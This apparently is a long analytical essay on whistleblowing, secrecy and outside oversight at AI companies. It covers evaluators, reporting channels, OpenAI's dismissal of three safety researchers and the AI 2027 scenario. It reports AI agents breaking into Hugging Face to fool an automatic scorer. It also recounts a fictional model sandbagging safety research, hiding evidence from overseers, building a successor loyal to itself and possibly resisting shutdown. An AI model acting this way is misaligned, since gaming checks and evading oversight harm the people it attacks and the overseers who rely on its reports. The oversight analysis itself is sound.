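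A cap on the rate of outgoing data would slow a leak of a model's weights but hardly affect whistleblowers. If the weights are a trillion numbers of one byte each, they take up about a terabyte, while a ten-page memo in plain text takes up roughly 30 kilobytes. At a limit of one megabit per second, sending the weights would take about three months and sending the memo would take less than a second. The cap would not protect training methods, though, because a page of notes on a method is no bigger than a whistleblower's memo.

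Siloing protects methods, and OpenAI had reason to restrict a repository in which almost any engineer could read about almost any project. The same restriction would stop an engineer from finding training data that taught a model to obey one executive. A company could reduce this risk by keeping an index, open to all staff, listing each project's purpose, the person responsible, the computing power it used and who could use the resulting model. The index would contain no code or methods, and a few projects might need vague descriptions. But an engineer who saw a large training job that had no entry in the index would know that something was wrong, and could report it without revealing how the model worked.

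Even measures that limit both kinds of misuse can slow a company down, and companies in a race may not want the delay. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". A chief executive who agreed with him might still accept controls that stopped his staff from stealing. He would have less reason to accept controls that also applied to him, unless a regulator or his board insisted.

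## Who may decide to break a project's secrecy

An insider who finds signs of misuse has to judge whether exposing them is worth the risk to security. She may be wrong about the misuse or the risk, and she can't ask the public what it would prefer without revealing the secret. The project's leaders have the formal authority to decide, but they may be the people she suspects. Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed this problem as it applies to state secrets, though it also arises inside companies.

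### Sagar's conditions for a justified leak

The political theorist Rahul Sagar argues in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013) that a democracy cannot fully control its government's secrecy. A government needs some secrets, so someone must check that it isn't using them to hide abuses. But legislators and judges mostly learn what the executive chooses to tell them, and they often lack the expertise to dispute its claim that disclosure would do harm. If they could demand to see everything, many more people would know the secrets, and some might leak them for partisan advantage.

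The phone records programme that Snowden exposed shows how much overseers can depend on the agency they oversee for information. The surveillance court had let the NSA search the records only within limits. In early 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the agency had been breaking one of those limits since 2006. The judges could not watch the searches and had relied on the agency's descriptions, which were inaccurate.

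A leaker can correct this because she needs nobody's permission. However, nobody elected her either. She may see only part of the picture or want to damage a political opponent, and if she stays anonymous, the public cannot hold her responsible for a mistake. Sagar therefore regards leaks as both an effective check on secrecy and an unaccountable use of power. He thinks an official is justified in making an unauthorised disclosure if she meets five conditions:

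- The disclosure reveals wrongdoing, in the sense of an abuse of public authority.
- She has clear and convincing evidence.
- The harm to national security is not out of proportion to the wrong she exposes.
- She discloses no more than she needs to, by the least drastic means.
- She identifies herself, so that others can examine her motives.

The last condition is demanding for someone who will probably face retaliation. Sagar recognises that few officials will accept that risk, so the public is left to rely on anonymous leaks, which are easier to abuse.

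In an AI project, getting evidence could be harder than finding the courage to come forward. The researcher who found an executive's unlogged account had only an access list as evidence, so she would fail Sagar's second condition if she went to a newspaper. But an investigator with the power to demand answers could find out what the account was for, so it makes sense to require much less proof from an insider who goes to an investigator than from one who goes to the public.

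### Delmas on whistleblowing as vigilantism

In *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015), the philosopher Candice Delmas compares an official who leaks state secrets to a vigilante. A vigilante who catches a thief may do some good, but he also takes a power that belongs to the police and courts. Similarly, a leaker who wants to challenge how the state uses its power takes over a decision about secrecy that the state has given to others. Delmas thinks this makes leaking wrong without a good enough reason, even if it turns out well.

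Delmas thinks there can be such a reason if the leaker acts with restraint and reveals something that the public ought to know and debate. This covers serious wrongdoing and lawful policies that citizens never had a chance to discuss. She therefore allows some leaks that would fail Sagar's first condition. A company that planned to keep its strongest model for its own executives might break no law and abuse no public office, but its plan could matter more to the public than many crimes.

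The wider test is dangerous because almost anyone can persuade herself that the public ought to know about a policy she dislikes. Unlike a state's secrets, a private company's have no democratic authority behind them, so an employee who reveals them isn't taking over a public power. That weakens the comparison with vigilantism, but leaked technology could do just as much harm.

Snowden's disclosure of one document, the secret order to Verizon, meets Sagar's conditions better than his disclosure of the whole collection. The order was clear evidence of a programme that a federal court later found unauthorised, its publication revealed little technical detail, and Snowden gave his name within days. PRISM had a legal basis, so exposing it fits Delmas's test better than Sagar's. But most of the files he took did not concern either programme, and his case would have been much stronger if he had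 taken only a few dozen pages. Letting journalists choose what to publish limited the harm, but it also meant giving them secrets he did not need to disclose.

### Why officials tolerate some leaks

The law professor David Pozen explains in *The Leaky Leviathan* (2013) why the American government constantly condemns leaks but rarely punishes them. By then, it had prosecuted only about a dozen people for leaks to the press in nearly a century under the Espionage Act. This is partly because leakers are hard to catch, but Pozen argues that senior officials also benefit from a system that leaves many leaks unpunished.

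Officials often give reporters secret information to test a policy or to send a foreign government a message they can deny. Pozen calls these disclosures "plants". Many other disclosures fall between a plant and a leak, because the source has some authority to speak but no clear permission. If the government punished every real leak, reporters and foreign governments would know that any unpunished disclosure was a plant, and would trust it less. Tolerating some real leaks therefore protects officials' ability to use plants.

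This arrangement gives whistleblowers some protection, since leaders who use leaks will hesitate to stop them. But it also lets leaders choose whom to punish. If a rule forbids almost all contact with outsiders and most staff break it without consequences, a manager who wants to remove a critic will have a ready excuse. A manager who dismisses someone for a real breach will also be suspected of using the rule as an excuse. Pozen describes how the system works but does not claim that it tolerates the right leaks.

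### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang. It later reconstructed the events in a report that Hindustan Times carried as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Korbak and Balesni had led a 2025 paper, with Wang among its co-authors, about chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. They argued that developers should keep this reasoning readable because it gives a rare view of how a model reaches decisions.

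In the summer of 2026, staff at some AI companies discussed models that would reason for longer but write down less of their reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid this. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the company's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got permission to talk to Greenblatt, and gave him a version without the company's secrets.

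Greenblatt was also a contractor for METR, helping it study the logs of the attack on Hugging Face. Korbak, OpenAI's contact with METR, exchanged messages with him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that Astra, OpenAI's newest model, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source within weeks. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to delete messages automatically. About a week later the company called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

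OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the dismissals. In a later note, which Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders wrote that the breach of trust went beyond what the three had described in their own letter, and that the company was very forgiving of honest mistakes. A spokeswoman said Signal was not an approved channel, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

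The researchers say they never received a written explanation, and each describes a different reason. Korbak told the Journal that managers objected to his contact with a third party through unapproved channels. Balesni says the company no longer trusted him because he was talking too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by advocates for AI whistleblowers. Wang says managers cited her access to an executive's email. She had received this access for recruiting and later asked the company to remove it, but it failed to do so, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself.

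| Question | OpenAI | The researchers | What outsiders still don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did they mishandle secrets? | Yes, in breach of clear rules | They never gave confidential information to anyone outside | What information the company means |
| Were the contacts with Greenblatt allowed? | Signal was not an approved channel | The contacts were authorised or part of the job | How far the permission went |
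| Did their views on safety matter? | No | They fear the dismissals will discourage dissent and outside scrutiny | What managers said in private |
| Who was The Information's source? | It has not publicly named one | Not them, and Greenblatt also denies it | The answer |

In their open letter, quoted in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three wrote that they had dealt with outside organisations in coordination with board members and senior executives. If so, some of those people could confirm what they had approved. The deleted messages are a bigger problem, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to prove whether anyone passed on a secret. Korbak considers disappearing messages ordinary security practice in Silicon Valley, and they do protect the owner of a stolen phone. But an employee who talks to an auditor would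 be safer with a record that both organisations keep.

Korbak says colleagues have told the researchers that they are now afraid to raise concerns or talk to third parties. *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, in The Hans India, reports that Wang worries staff won't tell auditors what is really happening. These accounts come from the people OpenAI dismissed, and no one has published a survey of its staff. The fear is still easy to believe, because OpenAI may have had excellent reasons but has kept them private, so its remaining employees can't tell which conversations would put their jobs at risk. Balesni has said that part of him hopes the explanation for the dismissals is a bad investigation by tired and suspicious people.

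Riley (2026), in *OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers accused of sharing confidential material*, recalls that OpenAI had already fired two researchers in April 2024 over alleged leaks. One of them, Leopold Aschenbrenner, later said he lost his job after sharing a safety document with outside researchers.

In the 2026 case, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three had shared, with whom, and why this deserved dismissal. They requested answers by 13 November. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, they also cited a New York Times report that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models months before the attack on Hugging Face. The executives reportedly answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. If the report is accurate, the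 employees used the official route and got a clear but unhelpful answer.

### Why the recipient and the subject made the case hard

The company accused the researchers of passing information to a safety researcher who already had a contract to examine OpenAI's agents. He had reason to keep confidences if he wanted to go on doing such work, and he could understand technical evidence that most legislators could not. The case would be simpler if the company had accused the researchers of selling Astra's design to a competitor or giving it to a newspaper.

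But a safety researcher can still be a security risk. Evaluators work with several companies, and METR, which has since hired Greenblatt, now has staff inside Anthropic. An evaluator who learned one company's best ideas might unintentionally reveal some of them to another. OpenAI could reasonably want to keep its designs from even honest people in that position.

The subject was also difficult. A model's architecture usually matters little to the public, but hidden reasoning would make it harder for people to notice if a model were deceiving them or carrying out a secret order. The public needs to know that the reasoning has become harder to read, and one sentence can say that without explaining how the new design works. A competitor would want that explanation, and even the one sentence would provide a clue, since a competitor who learned that hidden reasoning had improved Astra would know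 where to look.

If an employee secretly told an outside researcher about such a design, Sagar's conditions would count against her. Building a less readable model isn't an abuse of public authority, and by talking privately she would hide her identity from the public. Delmas's test would give her a better defense, because she could argue that society should debate the change before companies adopt it. The dismissed researchers deny doing this, and none of the above shows that they did.

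### Evaluators with employee-like access

A company can avoid some of these disputes by authorising outsiders to inspect its work. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, sees much of what its staff see, and reports to the public within agreed limits. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to such an arrangement, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, commits the companies to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no law enforces it, and it does not oblige companies to give an auditor the same access as an employee. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent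 audits and publish summaries starting in 2028, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

Six METR employees have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors. It wants evaluators to see the material and publish their evidence and conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR can publish without prior approval, but that Anthropic may remove customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

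UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators at the lowest level see less and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Anthropic compares evaluators at the top level to the inspectors that regulators station permanently in the largest banks. The comparison is imperfect because a bank cannot end its inspectors' access.

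Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR but excludes model architectures, which it considers especially likely to leak. This rule is sensible for most designs, since an evaluator rarely needs them to find misconduct, but it could become a serious gap if a new design hid the model's reasoning. METR could still test for hidden reasoning without seeing the design, for example by giving a model hard problems, altering some of its written reasoning partway through, and checking whether the answers changed. If they rarely did, the model was probably doing much of its reasoning outside the written text.

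METR's first major assessment under the arrangement shows how much a company can still withhold. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and to list the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know what kinds of evidence are missing, but they must trust METR's judgement about what that evidence showed.

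**OpenAI's pilots.** METR had much less time for its inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. Two METR staff and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) notes that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. In October OpenAI said it had also run a pilot in which people from METR and Redwood Research worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. According to Hindustan Times, METR reported that OpenAI had redacted some of the findings.

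On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the company presented the agreements as support for its commitments under the accord.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Some limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
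| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training by trial and error | A narrower scope than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks, with no public results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

These assessments could still find important faults. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) emphasises Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* also promises independent conclusions for both the public and OpenAI.

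However, critics argue that the access falls well short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes safety researcher Sydney Von Arx, who pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's Slack. If an employee OpenAI has not approved for contact approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such programmes, that it expects to deepen them, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

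The rule about contact may be reasonable for protecting technical secrets, but it makes Apollo a poor choice for a whistleblower, because an employee who suspected her managers of wrongdoing could not speak to the assessors in any depth without the company finding out. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

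The assessments are also limited in scope. They examine whether models misbehave, and thezvi notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They also don't appear to cover which executives use the strongest models, or for what. An evaluator could do all the agreed work well and still not discover that a chief executive was misusing a perfectly obedient system.

With a wider remit, a few evaluators could be more likely to expose a plot than many employees. In the earlier example, 50 staff who each had a 0.5% chance of speaking gave a 22% chance of disclosure. If six evaluators know about a plot and each has a 30% chance of speaking, because reporting is their job, the chance of disclosure is 88%. These figures are invented, and they treat each person's decision as independent, although people on one team influence each other. But evaluators do have the advantage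 that the leader did not hire them for their loyalty to him. Part of that advantage is lost if the company can approve every member of the team.

### Choosing whom to tell

An insider needs a recipient who is honest, independent of the suspect, and able to understand the evidence, act on it and protect any dangerous details. The ratings below are rough judgements about a private American company.

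| Recipient | Independence from the leaders | Technical expertise | Ability to keep secrets | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board | Often low, since members may be close to the chief executive | Mixed | High | High on paper, including dismissal of the chief executive |
| Embedded evaluator | Moderate, since the company controls access | High | High | Low beyond publishing or alerting others |
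| Regulator | Usually high | Moderate | Fairly high | High within its legal powers |
| Legislator | Usually high, though donations and party loyalty can matter | Usually low | Mixed | Moderate, and greater with control of a committee |
| Court | High | Low without expert witnesses | High if it seals the evidence | High once it has a case it can hear |
| Journalist | High | Mixed | Good with sources, poor with the story itself | Low except through publicity |
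| Public | High | A few people have a great deal | None | Indirect, through votes, protest and boycotts |

Boards have sometimes been weaker in practice than they look in this table. OpenAI's directors, for example, dismissed Altman in 2023 but could not prevent his return. A board can still be a good recipient when the suspect is a manager below the chief executive, or when its members have their own lawyers and technical advisers.

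Regulators can compel answers, but they may depend on the company for the facts, much as Sagar's legislators depend on the executive. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over attacks by its AI agents. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, he accused the company of obstructing his inquiries, and wrote in the complaint that it had answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with his office, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If Bonta is right, an employee could help him a great deal by telling him which documents exist, without copying any of them.

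A legislator can ask questions that no regulator has the authority to ask, but a letter such as Casar's cannot force a company to answer. Journalists can reach everyone else on the list, which makes them useful when official recipients already know about the misuse and have accepted it. Journalists also need no permission to publish, so an insider should bring them only documents that would be harmless if made public.

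No single recipient does everything well, so it often makes sense to combine them. Suppose an engineer finds training examples that seem to teach a model a secret loyalty. An evaluator could check whether the examples would have that effect and write a short statement that leaves out the method. A regulator or court could then use the statement to demand the original files. The public would learn that someone had tampered with the model, but not how. This would work only if the evaluator were allowed to pass the finding on, and none of OpenAI's agreements is known to allow that for misconduct by OpenAI's executives.

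### Escalation and dissent inside a centralised project

In a single state project, some of these recipients would no longer be options. A private board might have no authority, regulators might report to the president who ordered the work, and classification would rule out journalists. The project would need its own ways to report suspected misuse and to argue against a lawful policy. The two differ because a scientist who opposes a decision may not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

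The Manhattan Project had no reliable route for either. In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues at the project's Chicago laboratory signed a petition asking President Truman not to use atomic bombs on Japan unless he had made the surrender terms public and Japan had refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept it until 1 August, then passed it to the office of the secretary of war. Truman never saw it before the bombings. He might well have ignored it, but Groves, whose programme it criticised, had controlled when it was passed on.

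The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, as a better route for disagreement. Diplomats can use it to send a message to senior officials, who must reply, and the rules forbid reprisals. In 2017 about 1,000 diplomats used it to oppose President Trump's ban on travellers from several mostly Muslim countries. His spokesman responded that they should "either get with the program or they can go". The channel put their arguments on record, but it did not change the policy and could not protect them from the president's displeasure.

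A centralised AI project could adapt the idea by letting its scientists file signed or anonymous objections to major steps, such as giving a model control of military equipment. The leader would have to answer in writing before going ahead, and overseers outside the project would receive both documents. This would slow some decisions, so it would be sensible to use it only for the few that are hard to reverse.

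Reports of suspected misuse need a route that the suspect cannot block. If a report has to pass through three managers and each forwards 70% of unwelcome reports, about 34% will reach the top (0.7³). If the insider can instead send it directly to three recipients, each with an independent 70% chance of taking it up, the chance that at least one does is 97% (1 − 0.3³). The real figure would be lower if all three recipients owed their jobs to the same president. The recipients might be an inspector general, a judge with the necessary clearance, and the leaders of both parties on a congressional committee.

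Frightened staff would be more likely to use such a route if the project provided lawyers who have clearance, accepted reports without proof of intent, and confirmed when a recipient had read one. An independent office could keep copies that nobody in the project could delete. Staff would also need written rules on when they may speak to evaluators, which Korbak has asked companies to adopt. Clear rules also protect the employer, because if it dismisses someone who really did give away secrets, other staff don't have to guess why.

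Jeremie and Edouard Harris propose a duty to report, which could make it easier to speak up because an engineer could tell her colleagues that she had no choice. But it might also lead people to file many trivial reports to protect themselves. A duty limited to a few serious signs, such as an executive's unlogged use of the strongest model, would be easier to follow and harder to abuse.

Lawmakers would still have to decide what an insider may do if every official recipient ignores her. The Right to Warn signatories wanted companies to tolerate public disclosure at that point, but a government is unlikely to permit it for classified AI. It could instead let her take the evidence to any member of Congress, or to a panel of cleared evaluators from outside the project, if she gets no proper answer within a fixed period. Nobody could then lawfully silence her by controlling one office. She would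 also have less reason to break secrecy entirely on her own authority, as Snowden did.

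## Whether outsiders can act on a disclosure in time

An insider may speak too late even if nobody can silence them. Before a misuse meets any response, someone has to notice it, decide to speak and convince the people who check the evidence, and then someone with power has to act. Snowden's disclosures took two and a half years to end one surveillance programme, and Russia did not admit what Pasechnik had described until after the Soviet Union collapsed. An AI project might need only a few months to pull far ahead of everyone else.

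### How the delay adds up

The lengths in this table are invented.

| Stage | Slow case | Fast case | What the fast case needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | 10 weeks | 4 weeks | Access logs that people outside the leader's circle read regularly |
| Deciding to speak | 4 weeks | 1 week | Clear legal protection, and a lawyer and recipient the insider already knows |
| Verification | 6 weeks | 2 weeks | Experts who already have access, and records nobody could alter |
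| Decision | 12 weeks | 2 weeks | An official who can order a temporary halt without a new law |
| Total | 32 weeks | 9 weeks | |

Judging by past disclosures, even the slow case is optimistic. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied first reported the wrongdoing within a year of discovering it, but they may still have hesitated for many months. The Sunday Times questioned Vanunu for four weeks before it published. The 2019 complaint about President Trump and Ukraine took about six weeks just to reach the congressional committees.

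*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in April 2025, gives one possible timeline for an AI project. In the version where the race continues, the leading company has AI that can replace its best programmers in March 2027 and its best researchers in August. By December it has superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

In the slow case, if a leader began to misuse his AI systems that March, outsiders would stop him in October. If he began in August, they would not be ready to act until the following March, three months after superintelligence arrives. In the fast case, they could stop the August attempt in October. The scenario's pace of AI progress at this point is very uncertain, and slower progress would give outsiders more time.

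Better reporting channels do little to speed up the last stage, the decision to act. If noticing, speaking and verification all became fast but the decision still took 12 weeks, the total would be 19 weeks, more than twice the fast case. Congress is unlikely to pass a law in two weeks, so an official would need to have the authority to act already. According to Lau and colleagues, a group of business leaders has proposed that the government be able to halt the deployment of AI models that pose a catastrophic risk. An official could order a two-week halt on modest evidence, since a mistake would delay the company by only two weeks. But a president could use the same power to cripple a company that opposed him, so a court would have to review each halt quickly.

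### The leak in *AI 2027*

The scenario's leading company is the fictional OpenBrain, which is two months ahead of a Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain's strongest system, Agent-4, does most of the company's research. The staff responsible for making sure the company's AI pursues its developers' intended goals find that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some safety research, as if they had been doing it badly on purpose. Tools that examine the system's internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and taking over.

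The researchers set out their concerns in an internal memo, and the safety team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until it knows more. The evidence is circumstantial, and the company's leaders fear that a pause would give China the lead.

In October a whistleblower gives the memo to the New York Times. The public learns that Agent-4 exists and reads about its test results on biological weapons, persuasion and office work. Congress subpoenas executives, officials and researchers. Foreign governments demand a pause, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, already worried about OpenBrain's power, creates an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which hears both sides and votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

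*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. A few quick fixes make the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 secretly designs a successor that serves it. The successor controls what evidence the committee sees, and AIs of its kind eventually wipe out humanity. In the other, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain stops copies of Agent-4 from sharing a memory and brings in several dozen outside researchers, who catch the isolated copies telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down and builds systems whose reasoning people can read.

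The same leak happens in both endings of AI 2027, and changing two people's votes would turn one result into the other. Its *Summary* also points out that the people who decide stand to lose a lot of power if they slow down. The whistleblower gets the question in front of a committee that includes government officials, but has no influence over how the committee votes.

A leak that helps to stop a dangerous AI can leave a small group with more power than before. In the better ending, the president effectively shuts down the leading projects of five other American companies and has most of their computing power sold to OpenBrain. Control of the AI passes to between ten and twenty executives and officials, a few of whom fantasise about taking over the world. They hold back partly because their allies might betray them, and partly because the AI's readable reasoning would make a secret loyalty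 easier to detect. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), the AI Futures team later called this concentration of power a "less-than-desirable component" of the ending.

### Which assumptions the scenario depends on

The scenario is a thought experiment, and several of its authors' choices about what happens make the leak more effective than a real one might be.

The memo, the leak, the new committee and its vote all happen within about two months. In the slow case above, verification and a decision alone take 18 weeks. The newspaper's task is easier because the memo is a company document. An insider with only an access list would have to persuade reporters that the list mattered.

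OpenBrain still has about ten experienced safety researchers with access to Agent-4, and they can circulate a memo because they suspect the AI. If they suspected the chief executive instead, they would have good reason not to write one.

Shortly before the leak, the government wiretaps OpenBrain's employees and catches the last Chinese spy. The same wiretaps could easily expose an employee who called a reporter.

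**An AI that accepts defeat**

AI Futures Project concedes in *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* that a system as capable as Agent-4 might well resist a shutdown. If so, the committee's vote may come too late.

The White House is frightened and self-interested, but it is honest and has no part in the wrongdoing. If the president had ordered the misuse himself, his officials on the committee would have been a poor safeguard.

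The scenario is more convincing about how much the leak harms security. China has already learned of the plans for Agent-4 from its last spy, so the memo reveals much more to Americans and their allies than to Beijing.

### From the Hugging Face breach to Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, outsiders began to learn from another company that OpenAI's agents had attacked it. OpenAI had missed earlier signs. CyberScoop reports that a monitoring tool flagged the agents' activity on 27 June, but the run continued.

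Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives a timeline. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between the 11th and the 13th. Hugging Face told the public on the 16th, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI found evidence against its own agents on the 20th and accepted responsibility on the 21st. When Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it still did not know which model had attacked it.

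A second company, Modal Labs, said later in July that an OpenAI agent had got into its systems too, according to Fortune (2026). Koch and his co-authors list further targets that became public in September, including a German-language wiki, an Australian Medicare site and American government websites. They write that OpenAI kept at least one of these incidents quiet for weeks until outside investigators found it. They campaign for whistleblowers and harshly criticise OpenAI, but Sam Altman has admitted that the company disclosed the incidents more slowly than it would have liked.

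Outside investigators also corrected the first account of the attack. In July OpenAI (2026) said that its models had broken in to get the answers to a hacking test. On 26 August METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents could already produce answers, and had broken in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. About 700 agents took part, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

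The investigators depended on OpenAI for their evidence, including about 1,300 records of what agents had done and thought, and they looked mostly at a single week. But beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reproduces METR's assurance that, apart from redactions METR noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

Jacob Coxon read METR's findings while he was a researcher at Anthropic and told the Wall Street Journal that they shocked him, according to Hindustan Times. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, for about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic. Mint's *Who is Jacob Coxon?* reports that he raised his concerns with his managers and considered moving to safety work, but decided that even this would make him complicit in the race. He also talked to Kokotajlo, who told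 him that leaving was right.

Coxon resigned on 8 September, two months before any of his Anthropic equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In his announcement on X, he accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and said that AI developers sincerely think their technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, publicly agreed with him the same night (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). Within two days, Joe Benton of Anthropic and Josh Engels of Google had also announced their resignations, according to Mint's *‘They want to slow down’*.

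| Source | What it revealed | What followed by December |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | That AI agents had broken into their systems | OpenAI's admission and further inquiries |
| Outside investigators | The scale of the attack, its motive and at least one other incident | Coxon's alarm and closer attention from Congress |
| Insiders | That senior researchers feared a catastrophe and had no full plan to prevent it | Promises to slow down, hearings and many proposed laws |

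Two OpenAI employees had reportedly warned executives about poor monitoring, but the warning stayed inside the company, so outsiders could not act until someone had been harmed.

A coup would probably leave outsiders with even fewer clues. Hugging Face could find traces of the attack on its own computers, but a secret loyalty might harm nobody outside the project until its owner used it. The events of 2026 are therefore better evidence of how quickly outsiders respond to a scandal than of how they would discover a plot.

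### Which responses became binding

Company leaders responded fastest. Four days after Coxon resigned, Dario Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down, and Altman endorsed the idea. They may already have been moving toward that position, since staff at several companies had signed a letter over the summer calling for an international slowdown. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models after disclosing new incidents. The White House accord came three weeks after the resignation and, like OpenAI's pause, was voluntary.

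Congress had little time to pass anything. On 11 September, Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that the House would sit for only four more days before a six-week recess. Dozens of members, most of them Democrats, called for action. Their proposals included a compulsory "kill switch" for AI systems, a special committee and a ban on superintelligence. House Republican leaders showed no sign of hurrying, and many Democrats talked about what they would do in 2027.

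The warnings revived some existing bills. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on a federal programme to evaluate AI systems. In their letter, they relied on the agents' attacks, which are easier to verify than researchers' fears. But later that month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

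The November election may matter more than the September bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. Some of those voters were probably more worried about electricity prices than about superintelligence. A new House caucus plans to act as a rapid-response body when AI systems malfunction, which could help outsiders verify a disclosure faster, though a caucus cannot order a company to stop.

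By 1 December, twelve weeks after Coxon's warning, Representative Lori Trahan was still rewriting the main federal bill on frontier AI. Officials who already had legal powers were quicker. In September, Florida tried to stop OpenAI from developing new models unless independent safeguards were in place, according to Lau and colleagues. In October, New York's city council got AI companies to attend a hearing by threatening a subpoena.

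### A warning and a disclosure of documents

Coxon gave his judgement about where AI was heading and reported what his colleagues believed. He published no secret files, so he gave competitors nothing they could use, and OpenAI and Anthropic had little ground to accuse him of theft. He also reached the public within a few minutes, and his post was eventually viewed more than 150 million times, according to Fortune (2026).

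Nobody can verify a judgement the way the Sunday Times checked Vanunu's photographs, and other researchers can confirm only parts of it. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and added that Anthropic had no complete plan for controlling superintelligence. The probability is his opinion, but the claim about the plan concerns his own field of work, and Congress could test it by asking to see whatever plan exists. International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports that Samuel Marks, another senior Anthropic researcher, said concern tends to rise with seniority. If so, the public learned something about what the people in charge believe, even if those people are wrong about the danger.

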